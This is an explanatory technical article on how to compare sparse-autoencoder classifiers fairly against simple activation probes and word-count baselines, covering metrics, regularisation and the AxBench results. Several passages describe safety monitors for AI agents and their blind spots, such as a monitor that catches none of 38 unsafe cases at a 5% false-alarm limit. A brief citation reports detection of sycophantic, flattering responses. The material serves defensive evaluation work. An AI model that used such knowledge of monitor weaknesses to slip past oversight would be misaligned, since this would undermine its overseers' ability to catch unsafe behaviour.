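# Fair baselines for comparing interpretability-based classifiers with simple activation probes

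## Classifiers that read a language model's activations

An activation probe is a small classifier that detects a concept in a text, such as spam or a request for help with a cyberattack, from the numbers (activations) a language model computes while processing that text. Most probes compute a single weighted sum of these numbers, with weights fitted to labelled examples. Interpretability research tries to work out what the numbers represent. One of its main tools is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that learns without labels to rewrite the activations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Many of these entries seem to track recognisable concepts, so researchers also use them to build more elaborate classifiers. Whether these classifiers beat simple probes depends heavily on how the comparison is set up. Several early results changed once researchers tuned the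 simple probe, gave it the same words to work from, or tested both classifiers on new data.

### From a text to a score

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of typically a few thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer takes the current vectors and adds its output to them. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) describes this running sum, called the residual stream, as the channel through which layers communicate. An activation is the vector for one token at one layer. Google's Gemma-2-9B, which several of the main experiments use, has 42 layers, so a text of 200 tokens yields 8,400 activations, and anyone building a classifier has to choose which of them to use.

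Token position matters because information flows only forward through the text. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) gives the example of "The bar closes at 4" and "The bar is made of metal". The text up to and including "bar" is the same in both sentences, so the model's activation at that token is the same whether the word means a pub or a rod. Only the last token's activation can draw on the whole text.

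A linear probe turns an activation x into a score with a dot product and a bias:

score = w · x + b

The dot product multiplies each number in x by the matching weight in w and adds up the results. The bias b shifts the total up or down. For example, if the activation is x = (2, −1, 0.5), the weights are w = (1, 0.5, −2) and the bias is 0.3, the score is 2 − 0.5 − 1 + 0.3 = 0.8. Many probes then convert the score into a probability with the sigmoid function, which maps 0.8 to about 0.69. The probe flags the text if this probability is above a chosen threshold, so it would flag this text with a threshold of 0.5 but not with one of 0.9. A probe that scores every token also needs a pooling rule to combine the token scores into one score for the text.

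The weights w define a direction in activation space, and methods differ in how they find it. Difference in means subtracts the average negative activation from the average positive one, while logistic regression adjusts the weights until the scores predict the labels. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for detecting concepts and steering models towards them, compares several other methods from interpretability research. One uses the first principal component of the positive examples, which is the direction along which their activations vary most, and ignores the negative examples. Another, linear artificial tomography, pairs activations at random, scales each pair's difference to length one, and takes the direction along which those differences vary most.

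The practice goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which studied image classifiers and compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. A probe measures how easily a linear classifier can separate the labelled classes at a given point, without changing the network. In an untrained digit-recognition network, the random early layers alone cut the probes' error from 8% to 2%. A high probe score therefore does not show that the model uses the concept.

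### Sparse autoencoders and their latents

An SAE has an encoder, which rewrites an activation as a long list of mostly zero values, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild the activation from that list. In the notation of Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, the two steps are:

encode: f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

decode: x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Here W_enc and W_dec are learned weight matrices, b_enc and b_dec are biases, and x̂ is the rebuilt activation. Each entry of f(x) measures how strongly one latent is active on the token. The function σ produces the zeros in f(x). In the Gemma Scope SAEs, it keeps values above a learned threshold and sets the rest to zero. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x̂ plus a penalty for each active latent, so the SAE learns to rebuild the activation from few latents.

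Each latent has its own direction, a column of W_dec. The decoder multiplies each direction by its latent's value, then adds the results and b_dec. If only latents 12 and 407 are active, at 3.0 and 1.5, the rebuilt activation is 3.0 times the direction of latent 12, plus 1.5 times the direction of latent 407, plus b_dec. An SAE has many more latents than the activation has dimensions. Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs with between about 16,000 and about a million latents each, and their collection of more than 400 SAEs took over a fifth of the computation used to train GPT-3. The encoder also loses some of the information in the activation, and a classifier built on the latents cannot recover it.

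In the encoder formula, the value of a latent before σ is applied is the dot product of x with one row of W_enc, plus a bias. This is a linear probe whose concept nobody chose in advance. Jørgensen and Hansen therefore treat an SAE as a set of linear probes without known labels. To turn a single latent into a classifier, they compute the share of a text's tokens on which the latent is active and predict the label if that share exceeds a threshold. Comparing SAEs with simple probes thus largely means comparing directions that an SAE learned by reconstructing activations with directions fitted to labels.

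One latent may not be enough, so a k-sparse probe combines up to k of them. Gurnee and colleagues developed the method for language models using neurons, the individual units inside a layer, instead of latents. They used it to look for more than 100 features of text in seven models. Checking every possible set of k units soon becomes impractical, so researchers usually rank the units and keep the best. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues applied the method to SAEs in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). They ranked latents by the absolute difference between their average values on positive and negative training examples, then fitted a logistic regression to only the top k, mostly with k at 16 for legibility or 128 for performance.

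Because the sign does not matter, a latent can be selected for being active on the negative examples. In one dataset, the task was to tell whether a historical figure was male, and the most useful single latent was active on references to women.

### Measuring success, and what the usual measure leaves out

Kantamneni and colleagues score their probes by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. Suppose a spam probe gives two spam messages scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three legitimate messages scores of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. The first spam message outscores all three legitimate ones and the second outscores two, so five of the six pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 0.83. Random scores would give 0.5 on average,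 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The calculation involves no threshold. Nor does the share of positives matter: ten copies of every honest message would leave the 0.83 where it was. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026), a study of probes that detect faulty tool calls, recommends AUROC for this reason when the rate of errors varies between models. For someone who has to run a detector, though, the same property hides a cost. What that person wants to know is the precision, the share of alarms that are genuine, and precision depends strongly on how rare the positives are:

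precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

In this formula π is the share of positives among all texts, TPR the share of positives that the detector flags, and FPR the share of negatives that it flags. If a detector flags 80% of positives and 20% of negatives, then on a test set with equal numbers of each, four in five of the texts it flags are positives. If positives instead make up 2% of 1,000 texts, the detector flags 16 of the 20 positives and 196 of the 980 negatives, so its precision falls to about 0.075. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) reports a nearly identical precision of 0.076, or 12.2 false alerts for every true one, for a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 at a 2% attack rate. That detector used records of an AI agent's tool calls rather than activations, but the same arithmetic applies to both.

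AUROC also averages over all pairs of positives and negatives, while an operator who can tolerate few false alarms cares only about the top of the ranking. Suppose six out of 100 negatives outscore every positive, and the positives outscore the other 94. The AUROC is 0.94, but if the operator can tolerate only five false alarms, the threshold must be so high that the detector catches nothing. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) reports a similar case. One activation monitor for AI agents reached an AUROC of 0.922 but detected none of 38 unsafe cases at a threshold set for 5% false alarms. Gao had set a minimum of 40 unsafe cases beforehand and so considers the test too small to support a firm conclusion. On two other benchmarks, monitors that combined activations with visible text reached AUROCs of 0.957 and 0.935 and detected 64% and 72% of positives under the same false-alarm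 limit. These monitors are useful, though less impressive than their AUROCs suggest.

There is no agreed replacement for AUROC. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argue for plotting precision against the share of positives detected when positives are scarce. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reply that the area under that plot is not generally the better measure for comparing models, and that it can favour improvements in groups where positives are more common. A more direct option is to fix a tolerable false positive rate, such as 1%, and report the share of positives detected at that rate, which is one of the measures used in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026). An SAE probe that scores higher than a baseline on AUROC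 could still score lower on this measure, or the reverse.

### Training, validation and test data

These measures mean little if the classifier was trained on the same examples used to score it, so researchers split their labelled data into three sets. They use the training set to fit the weights and bias, and the validation set to choose settings such as the layer, the number of latents, or the strength of the penalty on large weights. They compute the final score on the test set, which should not influence any choice. If someone tries 50 variants and reports the best test score, that score is partly luck, and a method with more variants benefits more from luck.

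Kantamneni and colleagues set aside a fifth of the available examples for validation when they had more than 128. When they had between 13 and 128, they split the examples into six equal parts and validated on each part in turn after training on the other five. Each test set had at least 100 examples.

Ordinary test data come from the same source as the training data, while out-of-distribution test data differ systematically, for example in language, length or origin. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind built probes to detect cyberattack requests to Gemini models. They trained the probes on short prompts and multi-turn conversations, because training on very long inputs takes a lot of computing resources. They then tested them on long inputs and on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.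 Neither appeared in the training or validation data, but real users send both.

### Two reasons to compare

Part of the interest in these classifiers is that they could make monitoring cheaper. A company can monitor its model by having a second language model check every conversation, but this may double the cost. A probe adds almost no cost because the monitored model has already computed the activations. Kramár and colleagues report that their best probes perform about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to do the same job, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, and Google has deployed probes of this kind. A company choosing a monitor will use whichever cheap detector works best, so if an SAE probe only matches logistic regression, there is little reason to train the SAE for this purpose.

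The other reason is that SAEs themselves are hard to evaluate. They are meant to find the concepts that a language model uses, but no one has a list of those concepts to check them against. Researchers can ask a language model to describe what a latent responds to, but the descriptions are sometimes wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that identified Italian places with an AUROC of 0.989, although its description referred to "names of researchers and scientific authors". Measures of how well an SAE reconstructs activations are easy to compute, but they don't show whether its latents match the model's concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore proposed a harder test, using 113 yes-or-no datasets they assembled. If latents correspond to concepts, a few of them should make a good classifier, especially when labelled examples are scarce or noisy. A dense probe, which can use every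 number in the activation, is more likely to overfit in those conditions. Researchers have since used the collection to evaluate new dictionaries too. For example, *Beyond SAEs* (2026) grades dictionaries by what one or five entries can detect.

Steering and detection scores never measure an SAE or a probe direction alone. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, reports an example from CLaS-Bench, a benchmark for steering the language in which a model answers. Difference in means scored 84.5 when computed on raw activations and 42.3 when computed on SAE latents. But the first score came from layer 20 and the second from layer 25, and the layers available to each method differed, so the comparison does not show that the SAE caused the gap. Detection scores such as AUROC also depend on the labelled data,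 the layer, the tokens, the type of classifier and the effort spent on tuning. A difference between two AUROCs is evidence about the SAE only when the rest of the pipeline is the same for both.

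## The simple probes a comparison needs

Two simple probes can get very different scores from the same activations and labels, so an SAE probe may beat one and lose to the other. Whether it "beats simple probes" therefore depends on which probes the researchers tried and how well they fitted them.

### Difference in means, with and without whitening

With μ₊ and μ₋ for the average positive and negative activations, the difference-in-means direction is:

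w = μ₊ − μ₋

A variant also takes account of how activations vary within each class:

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies and how strongly each pair of coordinates varies together. Multiplying by its inverse has the same effect as "whitening" the activations (transforming them so that every coordinate has variance 1 and no two are correlated) before taking the difference in means. Statisticians have known this method as linear discriminant analysis since the 1930s. Marks and Tegmark (2023) introduced both versions as probes for language models in *The Geometry of Truth*, under the name mass-mean probing, and used them to separate true statements from false ones.

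A small example shows how much whitening can matter. Suppose that activations have two coordinates and that each class follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. Both coordinates have variance 1 within each class, with a correlation of 0.9. The positive mean is 2 higher than the negative mean on the first coordinate and equal to it on the second, so the difference δ is (2, 0). For Gaussian classes with the same covariance, the AUROC of any direction w is

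AUROC = Φ( w · δ / √(2 wᵀΣw) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The numerator is the gap between the classes along w, and wᵀΣw is the variance within each class along w. The 2 appears because AUROC compares two random examples, each with its own noise.

Difference in means gives w = (2, 0), which gives the second coordinate no weight. The gap between the classes is 2 standard deviations, so the AUROC is Φ(2/√2) = 0.921. The whitened direction is proportional to (1, −0.9), so its score is the first coordinate minus 0.9 times the second. The second coordinate alone carries no information about the class, but it is correlated with the noise in the first, so subtracting it cancels most of that noise. The gap is still 2, but the variance falls from 1 to 0.19, so the AUROC rises to 0.999. An SAE probe that scored 0.97 on these data would do better than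 difference in means but worse than the whitened version.

One weakness of whitening is that it relies on the correlations staying the same. If the correlation fell to zero in new data, subtracting the second coordinate would add noise, and the whitened direction would score 0.853 while difference in means stayed at 0.921. Marks and Tegmark therefore whiten only when the test statements come from the same dataset as the training statements.

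It also needs a lot of data. The covariance matrix of 3,000 coordinates has about 4.5 million distinct entries, and with only 1,000 examples the estimated matrix has no inverse at all. The usual repair is to add a constant λ to each diagonal entry:

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

When λ is zero, this is the whitened direction, and as λ grows it turns towards the plain difference in means. In the example, λ = 1 gives an AUROC of 0.988 and λ = 10 gives 0.936, so the SAE probe, at 0.97, would score worse than the first setting and better than the second. Ridge regression, which *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) uses to probe for grammatical forms such as plurals and past tenses, gives the same family of directions when there are two classes and the activations are centred.

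### Logistic regression and its penalty

Logistic regression adjusts the weights to minimise a loss. If yᵢ is 1 for a positive example and 0 for a negative one, and pᵢ is the probability that the probe assigns to "positive", the loss is

loss = −(1/n) Σᵢ [ yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ) ] + (λ/2) ‖w‖²

The first part penalizes confident mistakes. A positive example adds 0.11 to the sum if the probe gives it a probability of 0.9, but 2.30 if the probe gives it 0.1. The second part is the L2 penalty, which adds up the squared weights and so discourages large ones. An L1 penalty instead adds up the weights' absolute values and sets many weights to exactly zero. Kantamneni and colleagues used L1 for SAE probes and L2 for probes on raw activations.

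Marks and Tegmark prove that logistic regression without a penalty finds the whitened direction when the classes are Gaussian with the same covariance and data is unlimited. It does so because the log ratio of the two class densities is then a linear function of the activation, with weights Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋). Logistic regression would therefore also reach 0.999 in the example. It doesn't assume Gaussian classes, though, and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out that it can separate classes better when their means are a poor guide to where they differ.

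With real data, the result depends on λ. A very strong penalty pushes the weights close to zero, so the probe gives every example nearly the same probability. In that limit, w points in the same direction as difference in means. With almost no penalty, the probe can overfit. When activations have more coordinates than there are training examples, some direction nearly always separates the training classes perfectly. Logistic regression then approaches the separator with the widest margin, which depends only on the few examples closest to the boundary. The best λ is usually between these extremes and varies with the task, the number of examples and the noise in the labels.

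There is no particular reason to expect a software default to be that setting. Scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, sets the penalty through C, the inverse of the penalty's strength, which defaults to 1. It also sums the loss over examples instead of averaging it, so the same C means a weaker penalty when there are more examples. Kantamneni and colleagues tried ten values of C from 0.00001 to 100,000 for each dataset. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which fits classifiers to SAE latents, chooses among six values by cross-validation.

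*Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* keeps C at 1 in its main results, which is sensible because holding back some of its one to ten positive examples for validation would leave even fewer for training. It separately reports a sweep of C from 0.001 to 10,000. Its SAE probes also use C = 1, but this doesn't give them the same amount of regularisation, because SAE latents and raw activations are in different units and the study penalises them differently (L1 and L2).

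### Coordinates of very different size

Language model activations often have a few coordinates whose values are far larger than the rest. Suppose the classes differ by 2 on coordinate A, which has a standard deviation of 1, and by 10 on an independent coordinate B, which has a standard deviation of 100. A is informative and B is nearly all noise, but a difference-in-means probe gives B five times the weight because it uses only the gap between the class averages. Its AUROC is 0.53. Standardising each coordinate (subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation) raises the AUROC to 0.92.

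Logistic regression can learn to ignore B, but its L2 penalty also depends on the scale of the coordinates. If one coordinate's values are ten times smaller, it needs a weight ten times larger to have the same effect, and the penalty on that weight is a hundred times larger. Without standardisation, the penalty therefore favours coordinates with large values, whether or not they are informative.

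Standardisation does not remove correlation between coordinates. In the Gaussian example, both coordinates already have variance 1 within each class, and difference in means still reaches only 0.921. Standardisation can also hurt performance by magnifying coordinates that barely vary and carry only noise, so its effect is worth checking on validation data.

The means and standard deviations should come from the training data alone. *Represented but misread* (2026), which probes for information about a text's authorship, departed slightly from this rule by standardising each training set as a whole before splitting it to choose the penalty. Redoing the standardisation inside every split changed the gap between the classes by −0.03 standard deviations on average, and by between −0.20 and +0.12 in individual cases. This effect is small, but it could change the result of a comparison decided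 by a few thousandths of AUROC.

Scale also affects SAE probes, because ranking latents by the difference between their class averages can favour a latent with large values over one that separates the classes better. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* acknowledges this problem but still ranks latents this way, because it uses 1,024 of them and earlier work found that normalising helped only with fewer than 32.

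### Why keep difference in means?

Difference in means can be a better choice than logistic regression when there are few labelled examples. It estimates only two averages, whose errors shrink as examples accumulate, and it doesn't require estimating how thousands of coordinates vary together. It also has no penalty to choose, so all the labelled examples can go into the averages.

Difference in means can also hold up better than logistic regression on unfamiliar text. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) compared the two methods on medical questions written in several styles, using four language models. In one style, difference in means did better in all four models, by 0.070 AUROC on average. The gaps were small in the other styles. Marks and Tegmark tested both methods on kinds of statement absent from training, using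 three Llama 2 models. Difference in means did worse than logistic regression on the smallest model but about as well on the two larger ones.

Logistic regression and difference in means can also give different directions that separate the classes about equally well. Suppose a model represents truth along one direction and an unrelated feature along another that is not perpendicular to it. Logistic regression tilts its direction to cancel the unrelated feature, which improves classification but moves the result away from the truth direction. Marks and Tegmark tested this by shifting a model's activations along each probe's direction to make the model treat false statements as true. On a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means complete success, the logistic regression direction scored 0.13 in the 13-billion-parameter model and the difference-in-means direction scored 0.77. Both probes had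 been trained on statements about cities, and they were similarly accurate on the Spanish translations used for the test. A researcher who wants a detector should therefore include logistic regression, and one who wants the direction that affects the model's answers has reason to include difference in means too.

*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), a study of whether models follow the system prompt or the user when the two conflict, likewise found that difference in means, whitened difference in means and logistic regression gave three distinct directions, all of which separated the classes. But it shows each direction at a different layer, so some of the difference between them may come from the layer.

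Methods based on averages are only as good as the mix of examples they average. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* tested a probe that measures the angle between a text's activation and each class average, a close relative of difference in means. When the researchers added many synthetic spam emails written by a language model to a few real ones, this probe got much worse, perhaps because the synthetic emails were too alike and pulled the average towards themselves.

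### Nonlinear baselines

A linear probe can do little if the two classes have the same mean. For example, positive examples might lie near −3 or +3 on one coordinate and negative examples near 0, with both classes averaging 0. A theorem by Belrose and colleagues, which Marks and Tegmark discuss, implies that the best linear predictor then gives every example the same score. A method that can use more than one boundary separates the classes easily.

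An SAE probe can solve it too. The encoder sets small values to zero, so one latent could be active only near +3 and another only near −3. A linear classifier on those two latents would separate the classes. An SAE probe has the form of a neural network with one hidden layer, but that layer was trained without labels. If it beats logistic regression on raw activations, the reason may be its nonlinearity rather than a match between its latents and the model's concepts. Adding nonlinear baselines tests whether nonlinearity explains the gain.

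Kantamneni and colleagues included three nonlinear probes. K-nearest neighbours finds the training activations closest to a new one and scores it by the share of them that are positive. It needs no fitted direction, but its distances depend on the scale of every coordinate, including uninformative ones. XGBoost adds up many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. Rescaling a coordinate hardly affects the trees, but each split uses only one coordinate, so they are poorly suited to a concept that lies along a direction mixing thousands of coordinates. The third probe is a small neural network with one to three hidden layers of 16 to 64 units.

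They also tried another linear method, PCA regression, which keeps only the directions along which activations vary most and fits an unpenalised logistic regression to them. This works well if the concept causes much of the variation, but in the Gaussian example the concept causes little of it. With equal numbers of positives and negatives, keeping only the direction of greatest variation gives an AUROC of 0.82, lower than even difference in means.

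With up to 1,024 training examples and ten settings per method, ordinary logistic regression most often had the highest test AUROC. The simplest explanation is that most of the concepts in these datasets are close to linear in the activations, although flexible methods might have done better with more data. *Model Internal Sleuthing* also compares linear and nonlinear probes, but to study the model itself. If a small neural network recovers a word's grammatical form much better than a linear probe does, the model probably encodes that form nonlinearly.

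### Classifiers that see only the text

Some tasks hardly need a language model's activations. If most spam in a dataset contains the word "free", a program that counts words will detect it. The standard check is to fit a logistic regression to the word counts of each text, often with a weighting called TF-IDF:

weight of a word in a text = its count in the text × log(N / number of texts containing it)

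N is the total number of texts. A word that appears in every text gets a weight of zero, while a word that appears once in a given text and in 10 of 1,000 texts overall gets a weight of 4.6 in that text. The classifier ignores word order, except within short phrases if the researchers count those too.

*From Encoding to Generation* (2026), which probes for ten emotions in descriptions of situations, shows how a set of baselines helps to interpret a result:

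| Method | Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on shuffled labels | activations | 10.6% |
| Nearest class average | activations | 52.1% |
| Logistic regression, L2 | token vectors before the first layer | 54.5% |
| Logistic regression | weighted word counts | 54.6% |
| Logistic regression, L1 | layer 11 activations | 60.9% |
| Logistic regression, L2 | layer 11 activations | 63.6% |

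Word counts alone achieve more than four-fifths of the improvement from 10%, the score for guessing, to 63.6%. The model's processing adds about 9 points. The choice of probe matters even more. Assigning each example to the nearest class average scores 11.5 points below logistic regression, and also below word counts. With two classes, this method is difference in means with a threshold at the midpoint. Anyone who had used it as the only baseline could have reported an SAE probe scoring 58% as a clear success.

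Word-count classifiers do well on several tasks that matter for safety. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), they reach AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.98 on toxicity and jailbreaks, where slurs and stock phrases are strong clues. They do less well on sentiment, where a phrase like "not bad" can be praise even though it contains a negative word. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports that word-count classifiers reach AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.97 at detecting responses that flatter or defer to the user. Activation probes scored only 0.01 to 0.03 higher on Google's Gemma model and 0.03 to 0.08 higher on Meta's Llama. A word-count classifier also came close to the best probes in AxBench.

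When word counts score 0.97, an SAE probe has little room to outperform a dense one, and we learn little about either from a tie. Even then, the activation probe may not rely on the same words. A low word-count score shows only that a very crude classifier can't recover much from the text. It doesn't prove that the activations contain something absent from the text, because the model computes them from that text, and a sufficiently capable classifier could in principle recover anything in them from the same source.

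Word-statistics classifiers often fail on new kinds of text. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) trained several versions of one on synthetic conversations, and even the best was significantly worse than an activation probe on the paper's evaluation datasets.

### Missing, untuned and under-informed baselines

A baseline can be too weak for different reasons, and each has its own remedy. In the Gaussian example, the SAE probe scores 0.97 and would win if the researchers tried only difference in means. Adding the whitened probe would fix this. The SAE probe would also win if they left the whitened probe's λ at 10, where it scores 0.936. A search over λ would fix that. Finally, the SAE probe would win if the simple probe could read only the first coordinate, because no probe can exceed 0.921 from that coordinate alone, even with careful tuning. The remedy is to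 give the simple probe the same inputs as the SAE probe.

Text baselines can have the same faults. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) sensibly treats a probe as evidence of information inside the model only if it beats both a text-only classifier and always guessing the most common class. But the study fits its word-count classifier with the default C of 1 and compares it with the probe's peak score, so the reported margin may overstate the probe's advantage. The number of labels also matters. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, the AUROC of word counts on toxicity falls from 0.904 with about 5,000 labelled examples to 0.836 with 500.

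*Why2Speak* (2026) uses probes to predict whether a model will decide to intervene, and compares them with a baseline that uses word counts from the prompt. The probes do only modestly better than this baseline before the model reasons about the decision, but much better afterward. The study reasonably concludes that the reasoning adds information that was not recoverable from the prompt. This doesn't show that activations are needed to get that information, because the baseline didn't include the text of the reasoning. A word-count baseline that included it might have matched the probes.

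Unequal inputs have also favoured SAE probes. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2024 that SAE probes slightly outperformed simple ones. For each latent and each coordinate of the raw activations, they took the highest value anywhere in the text. Kantamneni and colleagues found that this works poorly for raw activations. A high value of a latent often means that its concept appeared somewhere in the text, but a single raw coordinate usually has no such meaning. The highest values of different coordinates can also come from different tokens. If two tokens have activations (3, 0) and (0, 3), the result is (3, 3), which matches neither.

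Gallifant and colleagues (2025) also reported an advantage for SAE probes, but their SAE probes could combine latents from the whole text, while the simple probe used only the last token. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that this difference in tokens may not fully explain why later work disagrees, since the studies also differ in the latents they select and the classifiers they train.

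## The AxBench concept-detection test

AxBench gave the opposite result to those early successes. Wu and colleagues released the benchmark in January 2025 and presented it at the machine learning conference ICML that year. The paper's title includes their conclusion that "Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders". In the detection half of the benchmark, difference in means reached an average AUROC of 0.942, compared with 0.695 for the SAE. However, only difference in means used labelled examples of each concept. When Wu and colleagues used the labels for the SAE too, its AUROC rose to 0.917.

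### How AxBench makes its data

The benchmark has four test sites, two layers in each of Google's instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B models. Each site has 500 concepts, taken from a language model's descriptions of Gemma Scope latents. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Rumbelow, 2026), which later reused the data, gives examples such as references to debugging tools, biographical information about a person, and terms related to "root" in mathematics.

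For a positive example, a language model receives an instruction and writes a response that includes the concept. An ordinary negative is a response to an instruction with no concept added. Hard negatives test whether a detector responds to the concept or only to a word often used with it. To make them, the language model lists words related to the concept, picks those with several meanings, and writes texts that use them in an unrelated sense. A text about tree roots would be a hard negative for the mathematical concept.

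Each concept has 72 positive and 72 negative texts for training, and 36 of each for testing. Hard negatives appear only in the test set. The main result is the AUROC for each concept, averaged over all 500 concepts. Wu and colleagues say the data cost less than a cent per concept to generate.

### The scores

These are the main averages over the four sites, from Stanford NLP's *Concept detection leaderboard*:

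| Method | What it needs for each concept | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | positives and negatives | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | positives and negatives | 0.940 |
| ReFT-r1 | positives and negatives | 0.938 |
| Prompting | a description | 0.929 |
| SAE-A (latent chosen with labels) | positives and negatives | 0.917 |
| Word counts | positives and negatives | 0.914 |
| Linear artificial tomography | positives | 0.712 |
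| SAE (latent chosen by its description) | a description | 0.695 |
| First principal component | positives | 0.652 |

ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues' own method, learns one direction per concept and uses it both to detect the concept and to steer the model towards it. Prompting means giving a language model the concept's description and asking it to judge whether the concept is present in the text.

A test set of 36 positives and 36 negatives contains 1,296 positive-negative pairs. On average, difference in means puts about 75 of them in the wrong order, SAE-A about 108, and the plain SAE about 395.

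The top three methods are too close to rank, and they change places from site to site. The gap of 0.025 between difference in means and SAE-A is harder to put down to chance. At this test size, the sampling error in one concept's AUROC is roughly 0.03, and averaging over 2,000 combinations of concept and site brings it below 0.001. (Variation between concepts adds some more uncertainty.)

The lowest score on the leaderboard is 0.246, for input × gradient, which uses gradients to estimate how much each token matters. A score this far below 0.5 means that the method ranks texts informatively but backwards. A few labelled examples would be enough to show that its scores need reversing, and reversing them would give 0.754, which is better than the plain SAE.

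### Where the gap comes from

For each concept, the plain SAE uses the latent whose description supplied that concept. SAE-A uses the same dictionary but ignores the descriptions. It measures how well every latent separates the 144 training texts and keeps the best one. The overall gap then splits into two parts:

0.942 − 0.695 = (0.917 − 0.695) + (0.942 − 0.917)

0.247 = 0.222 + 0.025

Choosing the latent with labels closes 90% of the gap, so the headline result depends mostly on labels and descriptions, and much less on whether the dictionary contains a useful latent.

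SAE-A searches some 16,000 latents using only 144 texts, but its AUROC of 0.917 comes from the test set, so overfitting doesn't explain it. If the latents were independent and unrelated to the concept, the best one would still reach a training AUROC of about 0.69 by chance, but it would average 0.5 on new texts. The latents SAE-A picks therefore track the concepts, or at least something correlated with them in the data.

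The descriptions work badly for the plain SAE because errors in them produce test texts that don't match what the latent detects. A language model looks at texts on which a latent is active and describes what they have in common. Another step generates new texts from that description, and the latent then has to be active on those. If the description is too broad, the latent will miss many of the new positives even if it is a good detector of something narrower. If the description is wrong, as with the latent for Italian places that Kantamneni and colleagues found, the latent is tested on the wrong concept. Difference in means does not rely on the description, because it learns from the same kind of text that it is tested on.

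Christopher Potts, a co-author of AxBench, makes a related point in *Methodological disaster zone* (2026), the annotated lyrics of a song about the dispute over SAEs. He notes that automatic descriptions are not part of the SAE's mathematics, so any guarantee about how faithfully the SAE reconstructs activations doesn't extend to them. On this view, the 0.695 measures the SAE and the describing model together. That is still a fair test for someone who plans to look up latents by their descriptions, as many people do.

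The plain SAE is best compared with prompting, because both start from a description and use no labelled texts. The SAE scores 0.695 and prompting scores 0.929. SAE-A is best compared with the probes that use the same 144 labels, and it scores about 0.02 lower than they do. Prompting needs a language model to read every text, so a user might accept some loss of accuracy to use a latent, which takes less compute, but a gap of 0.234 is large.

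The remaining 0.025 may partly reflect the way latents produce scores. A latent is exactly zero on many texts, and AUROC counts each tie between a positive and a negative as half. Suppose a latent is active on a share p of the positives and on none of the negatives. Then

AUROC = p + (1 − p)/2 = (1 + p)/2

An AUROC of 0.917 corresponds to p = 0.83, so a latent with no false alarms could get SAE-A's score by missing one positive in six. The plain SAE's 0.695 corresponds to p = 0.39. Real latents are also active on some negatives, but the formula shows how much misses alone can lower a narrow latent's score. A second or third latent might catch some of the missed positives, but AxBench allows only one per concept.

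For someone who needs a single detector, the SAE's training cost also matters. Potts estimates that training the Gemma Scope collection would cost $210,000 to $350,000 in computation, not counting running the language model and storing its activations. Spread over more than 400 SAEs, that is roughly $500 to $900 each. This looks expensive compared with a cent's worth of labelled texts, but less so for someone who wants thousands of detectors at the same layer.

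### When positives are rare

Half of the texts in the main test are positives, a much larger share than a monitor would receive in practice. Wu and colleagues therefore include a second detection test in AxBench, with 100 negatives for every positive. This test needs a measure such as precision, because AUROC does not depend on the ratio of positives to negatives.

The methods could rank differently here. The latent from the last example is active on 83% of positives and no negatives. To catch the same 83% of positives, a dense probe with an AUROC of 0.942 and Gaussian score distributions of equal variance would have to flag about 10.5% of negatives. With 36 positives and 3,600 negatives, both detectors would catch 30 positives, but the probe would also raise about 380 false alarms, giving it a precision of 0.07. The latent would have a precision of 1 despite its lower AUROC.

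This is the most favourable case for the latent, since a false alarm rate of 1% would lower its precision to 0.45. But it means that the AUROCs in the table don't determine the ranking at 1% positives. The extra negatives also have to be new texts, not copies, because with only 36 distinct negatives the smallest observable false alarm rate above zero is 1 in 36, or 2.8%.

### Problems with the design

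One language model wrote the training positives and a different one wrote the training negatives. Models differ in vocabulary and phrasing, so a classifier can partly separate the two groups by detecting which model wrote each text. Word counts are well suited to detecting these differences. The word-count classifier's score of 0.914, only 0.003 below SAE-A, could therefore reflect the vocabulary of the concepts, the style of the models, or both.

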